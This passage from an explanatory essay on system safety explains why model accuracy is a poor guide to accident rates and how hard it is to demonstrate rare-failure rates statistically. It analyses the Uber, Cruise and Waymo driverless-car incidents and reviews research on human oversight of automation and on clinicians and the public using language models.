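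When Leveson returned to the accidents in 2017, she found that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and assuming that a program with a good record would be safe in a new machine. Radiation overdoses had continued, and in some of the later accidents operators could not see or respond to error messages. She praised the FDA's response to the Therac-25 but considered its later regulation of medical software weak.

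Leveson also claimed that in every software accident she had investigated or read about, someone had previously used a risk calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ fits that claim. But she looked only at accidents, so her experience cannot show how often similar calculations were correct. AECL's 1983 analysis, which omitted programming errors, more clearly illustrates her complaint about leaving out whatever is hard to quantify. She added that people then seem to trust the calculated number more than actual experience, as AECL did when it dismissed the burns at Yakima.

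## Why a test score does not give an accident rate

AECL gave no justification for its figure of 10⁻¹¹. Developers of machine-learned systems usually have more evidence, because they have run their model on thousands of labelled cases and counted the errors. But a model with 99 percent accuracy is not necessarily five times as safe as one with 95 percent, because the number of people hurt also depends on several things that the test did not measure.

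### From exposures to accidents

Take the device from the first section, which stops a car's engine when a model judges that the driver has left for good. The expected number of carbon monoxide accidents is

N × P(D) × P(U | D) × P(H | U, D),

where the vertical bar means "given". N is the number of exposures, here the times that drivers park. D is a dangerous situation, such as a driver walking away from a running engine in a closed garage. U is an unsafe output, in this case "coming back". H means that nothing downstream, such as a timer or a carbon monoxide detector, prevents the harm.

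Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers park 10 million times and that one occasion in 100,000 is dangerous, or 100 in total. If the model is wrong in a tenth of those cases, ten engines keep running. If timers and detectors catch half of those, there are five accidents.

Accuracy is relevant only to the third factor, P(U | D), and measures even that poorly because it averages over all 10 million occasions. If a model got all 100 dangerous cases wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.001 percentage points, while accidents would rise from 5 to 50.

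In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) makes a related criticism of training, which is that the objective a model optimises combines many risky scenarios into one function without specifying any of them. He recommends expecting the model to fail and examining the fail-safe measures around it, which means working on the fourth factor. If the timer caught 99 of every 100 engines left running, the number of accidents would fall from five to 0.1.

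The first two factors depend on where people use the device. If the carmaker starts selling it in a colder region, where drivers close the garage door sooner, P(D) rises even though the model has not changed. Similarly, the alignment program had not changed when engineers reused it on Ariane 5.

### One hundred thousand scans

Suppose hospitals use a model to flag urgent cases among 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 really are urgent. The figures are again invented.

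| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Urgent scans missed | 400 | 50 |
| Urgent scans flagged | 600 | 950 |
| False alarms | 600 | 4,950 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 16% |

Model A makes 1,000 errors and model B makes 5,000, but A misses eight times as many urgent cases. A program that labelled every scan "not urgent" would also score 99 percent, and it would miss all 1,000 urgent cases. Many classifiers calculate a score for each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so A and B could be the same model with different thresholds.

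Model B therefore looks safer, as long as somebody acts on its alarms. But five in six of those alarms are false, and staff who keep opening harmless scans may stop responding quickly. If they ignore half of the true alarms, 475 urgent patients go unhandled in addition to the 50 that B missed, for a total of 525. Model A leaves 400 unhandled if staff heed all its alarms. B loses its advantage once staff ignore more than about 37 percent of its true alarms.

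The formula above leaves out those 475 patients, because in their cases the model's output was correct. A complete count needs a second term for accidents that follow a safe output:

N × P(D) × P(not U | D) × P(H | not U, D).

For model B this is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 475. Testing the model alone cannot measure the 0.5, which depends on the staff, their workload and how often the alarm has been false before. The comparison is also generous to A, since half of A's alarms are false. It shows that the ranking of the two models can reverse twice, first when counting misses instead of errors, and again when counting unhandled patients instead of misses.

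### Errors that come together

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 hospitals each see ten of the urgent scans. If model A's misses are independent of each other, a given hospital has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all ten. If the model instead fails on images from one make of scanner, which 40 of the hospitals use, those 40 miss every urgent case and the other 60 miss none. In both scenarios, the model misses 400 scans and its accuracy is 99 percent.

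Reading each scan twice with the same model would not help. A second model could share many of the misses, as the separately written missile programs did, especially if its developers trained it on the same images.

Clustering also matters for machines in the field. A human driver's dangerous habit puts one car at risk, whereas a software fault is present in every car that runs the program. Over many years, the fleet may average as many accidents as human drivers do, but its accidents can happen close together when weather or road conditions trigger the fault.

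### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a case in which, unlike in the examples so far, the label itself was the problem. Kroll and colleagues use it as an example of poor risk perception. American health care providers used a model to decide which high-risk patients should receive care. The developers wanted to identify the sickest patients, but they used health care costs as a proxy for illness. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs.

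Better predictions would not have fixed this. Suppose two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $6,000 next year, and a program offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. If a model predicts both costs to the dollar, the program turns the second patient away. The model's measured error is zero because the test counts this unsafe output as correct, yet P(U | D) is high for people like the second patient.

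According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their proxy hid it. The mistake resembles instructing the reactor program to hold the valves still as a proxy for keeping the temperature steady. Here too the remedy is to change the target, for instance to a direct measure of illness. Accuracy then becomes informative again, within the limits already described.

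### The rule of three

If accuracy is the wrong quantity to measure, one could instead watch the whole system for accidents. How high could its accident rate still be after n hours without one?

With a constant rate λ, the probability of no accident in n hours is exp(−λn), as in the reliability formula. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would make the observed result less likely than 5 percent. Setting

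exp(−λn) = 0.05

gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: zero events in n hours puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, at 95 percent confidence. The limit does not mean that the rate is probably close to 3/n. It means that a system with a higher rate would have got through the test cleanly less than one time in twenty. A single accident during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

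Even if nothing had gone wrong during AECL's 2,700 hours of use, those hours would have supported a limit of one dangerous event in 900 hours. To support the airliner limit of one catastrophic event in a billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion hours without such an event. That is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop, or about a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day.

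The rule also applies to test sets, with cases in place of hours, but only the dangerous cases count towards a limit on P(U | D). Suppose a model makes no errors on 2,000 scans, 20 of which are urgent. At 95 percent confidence, its overall error rate is below about 0.15 percent, but its miss rate among urgent scans could be as high as 14 percent. (The shortcut 3/20 gives 15 percent because it is slightly inexact for such small numbers.) These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Twenty urgent scans from a single scanner at one hospital are even weaker evidence about other hospitals.

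### Testing for failures that almost never happen

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the best-known case against using tests to demonstrate very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program allowed to fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that a test seldom included more than ten.

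Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem, such as finding and repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Even if the trend held that far, finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

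Another way is to run several versions of a program and take a vote. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the calculated rate of joint failure is around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Butler and Finelli supposed that the true rate was 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers could then test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs, as the one with 27 versions did, but they cannot confirm it for very reliable ones.

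They found an exception. If a program receives an input only once a day and engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the target rate falls to 1.3 years. Engineers also need a quick way to tell whether each answer is right. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it this way saves no time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it. Someone who begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees n hours without a failure, should expect the system to survive another t hours with probability

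n/(n + t).

When t = n, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free, but they tell us very little about the next million. Littlewood likewise concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that we can scientifically justify claims only for relatively modest levels of reliability.

Road deaths are more frequent than the failures that worry aircraft engineers, but they are still too rare for test driving to establish their rate quickly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day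 and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that assumes perfect driving. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent range of the normal distribution. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be rarer.

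*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for these two figures, because the 275 million miles come from an exact formula for zero failures and the normal approximation is adequate for 96 deaths.

A more serious objection concerns what people knew before the driving began. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of system safety engineers, a researcher who had reanalyzed the problem with colleagues points out that nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions. So the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

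Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that their car's rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and see a 10 percent chance that it is 5. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces that 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. If the feared rate is 1.5 instead of 5, the same miles reduce it only to about 4 percent. The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, which somebody has to justify with evidence other than mileage.

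### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Kalra and Paddock thought test driving could more easily measure the rates of less severe events. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury or a crash would be informative. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

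*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most careful independent comparison. It covers an earlier part of that distance, about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or possibly for only 22 percent of 736 incidents, which came from all companies and included supervised driving.

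Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent), and crashes with known injuries were 81 percent less frequent. Chance cannot explain these results, but the judgement about what people would report is subjective.

The fleet had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but this is little evidence that it is safer than human drivers. At the human rate for those areas, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

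Over the full distance driven to June 2026, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies roughly 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. At 95 percent confidence, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about eight over the same distance, so if the human benchmark is sound, the reduction is more than 85 percent. This figure combines deaths and serious injuries. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have killed about three people over this distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles the report calls for.

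Several things limit how far these results extend:

- The IIHS comparison excluded freeways, where the driverless cars did not operate at the time. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.
- Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.
- Results varied by city. The crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.
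- Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them does not make a car as safe as a careful driver.

The results do not transfer to other companies either. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 comparable crashes in the same data, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage.

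### Counting dangerous failures directly

Statisticians can reply that if accuracy counts the wrong failures, engineers should define a failure as an event that hurts someone and estimate its rate for the whole system. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety is no longer a strong objection to measurement when only harmful failures are counted.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues for putting numbers on the reliability of software itself. He argues that these numbers matter for showing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a common British standard. He thinks engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard that does not require numbers may miss chances to reduce risk.

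Driverless fleets support this reply. Waymo's crash rate reflects the combined effect of the software, the choice of streets, the remote staff who assist the cars and the behaviour of other drivers. Calculating it did not require knowing any model's accuracy. The crash rate measures a system property, which is what Leveson wanted engineers to attend to, although she doubts the value of such numbers for making decisions.

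Judging safety from the operating record works for taxis partly because the benchmark is lenient. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for catastrophic events on an airliner. A system held to the airliner limit could run for decades before anyone could tell from its record whether it met that limit.

An accident rate also includes only the harm that someone recognises. A crash is hard to overlook, but patients whose needs a model underestimates are not counted until a researcher compares their predicted costs with their illnesses. The count describes past conditions, and each change to the software or move to a new city weakens the rule of three's assumption that the rate is constant. Most of the system stays the same after an update, so some of the older miles are still relevant, but nobody has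 an exact rule for how many to keep.

Engineers often try to save time by counting minor events and estimating the number of serious ones from them. This works only if the ratio between the two is stable. In the IIHS data, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate and its injury crash rate was 81 percent below, so anyone who applied the human ratio would have overestimated its injury crashes. The same method would underestimate serious events for a system that fails rarely but badly, which is the more dangerous error.

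Finally, fleet statistics become available only after deployment. Waymo collected its 270 million miles on public streets, among people who had not agreed to take part in a test. Before the first driverless trip, the company had to judge the cars safe enough from supervised driving, simulation and analysis of what could go wrong.

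## Driverless-car accidents and the parts around the perception model

To learn how a driverless car comes to hurt someone, investigators have to trace a single accident through the car's equipment and the people supervising it, because crash rates do not show this. Three well-documented cases, in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, also make it possible to ask how much a more accurate model would have helped.

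### From sensors to brakes

A driverless car processes sensor data in several stages before it steers or brakes. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the surroundings. Perception software, which relies heavily on learned models, combines their data to detect objects, label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else, and track it over time. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, planning software chooses a path and speed to avoid the objects, and control software operates the steering and brakes.

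A person supervises all this. In a test car, an operator sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A driverless taxi instead has remote staff who can send it information or advice.

In a car built this way, the planning software works from a list of objects with labels and predicted paths, not from the raw images. The car can therefore fail to brake for a person even when its sensors detect her in time.

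### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 that evening, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

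| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still after each change, otherwise travelling along the next lane |
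| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, software plans to slow gradually |
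| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in time by braking at about a quarter of the maximum that Uber's software allowed.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated that object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Velocity can't be calculated from a single position, so after most changes the software treated the woman as a new, stationary object in another lane. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it predicted that she would move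 along the road with the traffic. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software could check the danger or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

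Removing the delay alone would have helped little. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Uber later abolished the delay, let the car brake even when braking could only soften an impact, and allowed deceleration to increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. With those settings, the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph.

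The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

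That left only the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the collision.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing.

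The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB understandably put the operator first, since she was breaking a clear rule. But Uber had made one person responsible for every emergency that its software would not handle, and people are known to be poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

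### What a better classifier would have changed

The accident was partly a failure of perception. The woman would probably have survived if the classifier had labelled her "pedestrian" from the start and kept that label. Uber's software did not assume that pedestrians outside a crosswalk would cross the road, but it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity as long as the label stayed the same.

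Better prediction might have prevented the collision even with the wrong label. When the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's own braking limits. To brake in time, the software would have had to keep her earlier positions and recognise that a bicycle can cross a road.

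Uber knew about crossings of this kind. Its operators met pedestrians crossing between intersections, and their closed-course training included motorised dummies that did the same. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet the software had no goal corresponding to this kind of crossing.

After the crash, Uber added that goal and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In the company's simulation of the accident, a September 2018 version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation combined better labels with better prediction, so it does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

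With a better classifier, the braking delay, the inactive Volvo brakes and the lack of supervision would still have been there the next time it made a mistake. Uber had removed Volvo's emergency braking and the second operator, either of which could have caught its software's errors, much as AECL had left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a check for faulty parts would have found nothing.

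### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made a pedestrian's injuries worse after it had hit her and stopped. She had entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the taxi's, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about six metres.

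Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He cautions that both reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi at first accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, before they collided. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so the taxi kept accelerating. More accurate classification would not have helped at this point.

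After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented that impact, but the software did not send a braking command until about half a second later, when it was responding to an unidentified object in the road.

The software's next error was to classify the impact as a side collision. The woman was so close to the taxi that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. Because of the classification, the taxi began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but pulling over reduces risk only if nobody is under the car. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped because a wheel was slipping against her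 body. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. That wait would have protected the woman even if the software had misjudged the impact in the same way. It would also leave more cars standing in traffic, and he suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design. Standing still is not always safe, as the overheated reactor showed, but on a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a few seconds usually does little harm.

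Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but it acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise then made it harder for regulators to judge the danger. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, staff tried to show officials a full video and waited for them to ask about it, but internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Nobody pointed out the dragging in these first meetings with state and federal regulators. The investigators found no proof of intent to mislead, though they interviewed no regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles.

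Until then, Cruise had kept its fleet running. Its chief executive called the accident "extremely rare" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Before that night, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. This record gave little indication of what the software would do with a person under the car, because the software would face that situation only after a collision.

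### School buses in Austin

A remote assistant consulted before the car moves can still give the wrong answer. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025 the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation because a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta had not stayed stopped for one. Waymo found a software problem that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company updated the software by 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

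By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases. In one of them, according to a district letter quoted in The Robot Report, a taxi passed the bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle".

Further incidents followed the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus that was picking up children with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the arms were still out.

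The software had correctly stopped the car, but the human check overrode it. A better classifier might have made the question unnecessary. Waymo could also require a second person to confirm before a car passes a possible school bus, though both people might misread the same unclear picture. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause, so it is too early to know which change would help most.

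Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that Waymo's safety chief said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The January case gives this some support, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a comparison with human drivers requires rates, which one bus stop cannot provide. Crash statistics also leave out these incidents, although each was a hazard that could have led to a child's death. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem.

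### Crashes that better perception prevents

Accident investigations show mostly the failures of perception software, because a car that recognises a pedestrian and stops rarely prompts an inquiry. The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off was also a perception system that used radar and a camera to detect people. In European tests, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing in front of it at speeds up to 37 mph.

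After its Tempe investigation, the NTSB told the US Senate that automated driving and collision avoidance could significantly reduce crashes, injuries and deaths. It linked the large majority of the 36,560 American road deaths in 2018 to human error. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that some driverless cars have since achieved part of the reduction the agency thought possible.

Improving perception is therefore worthwhile, and in Tempe it would probably have prevented a death. The Volvo brakes used separate sensors and could act during the second in which Uber's software was suppressing braking, so they did not need to be better than that software at classifying objects in general.

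## What happens when people use an accurate model

Uber relied on an operator to take over in an emergency, and Waymo relied on a remote assistant to recognise a school bus. Designers who add a person in this way usually expect the person and the software together to do at least as well as the software alone. Researchers have tested this expectation, often in medicine, and found that the combination frequently does worse.

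### The tasks automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this might happen. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automated such plants partly because they considered operators unreliable. They then left the operators the tasks they did not know how to automate, which could be an arbitrary and difficult collection.

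Automation also takes away the practice that these tasks require. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a computer do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and he has to take over just when the process is behaving abnormally. He also lacks a detailed picture of its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

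Just watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

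Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. An operator who is wrong more often than the computer can still correct it if the two make different mistakes, or if the operator can see something the computer cannot. Bainbridge's description of the job as "an impossible task" is therefore too strong. Only experiments can show whether operators correct the computer often enough to help.

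Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

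### Air France 447 and the blame for accidents

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose would have restored lift, but the nose rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

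The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, so the accident fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, also uses the accident to discuss blame. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

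Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges.

Elish acknowledges that operators do not always get the blame. The press blamed the Therac-25's computer, partly because months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Her account rests on a few well-known cases, and it describes headlines better than official reports, since the NTSB also criticised Uber.

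Blaming the operator gives a company less reason to make its equipment safer. Dobbe cites Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the operator's work environment, so reducing it requires changing that environment. He also relays a warning that when laws require human oversight of AI, a nominal check can make a harmful system look acceptable and leave front-line staff responsible for failures they had little power to prevent. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators acted in good faith on the information they had.

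### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model improves doctors' diagnoses. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

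The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent. Every surviving transcript showed that the physicians with access to GPT-4 had consulted it.

The comparison with GPT-4 alone is less certain than the comparison between the two groups of physicians. It uses only three runs on six cases, and its confidence interval is 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 also benefited from instructions the researchers had refined and from a complete case summary in which a clinician had already collected the relevant facts. A doctor seeing a real patient has to gather those facts first.

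The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have given the model poor instructions, held on to a first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists these proposed explanations and notes that the trial tested none of them.

The result also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the group with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, that would add about an hour of work.

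Changing how physicians use the model can help too. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85 percent and those who gave their own first averaged 82, compared with 75 for clinicians using conventional sources. The model alone scored 90. A structured exchange therefore gave clinicians much of the benefit that physicians in the first trial had failed to get from the model, at least on written cases.

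### Members of the public with chatbots

People without medical training have a harder task, because they have to decide which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose among five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

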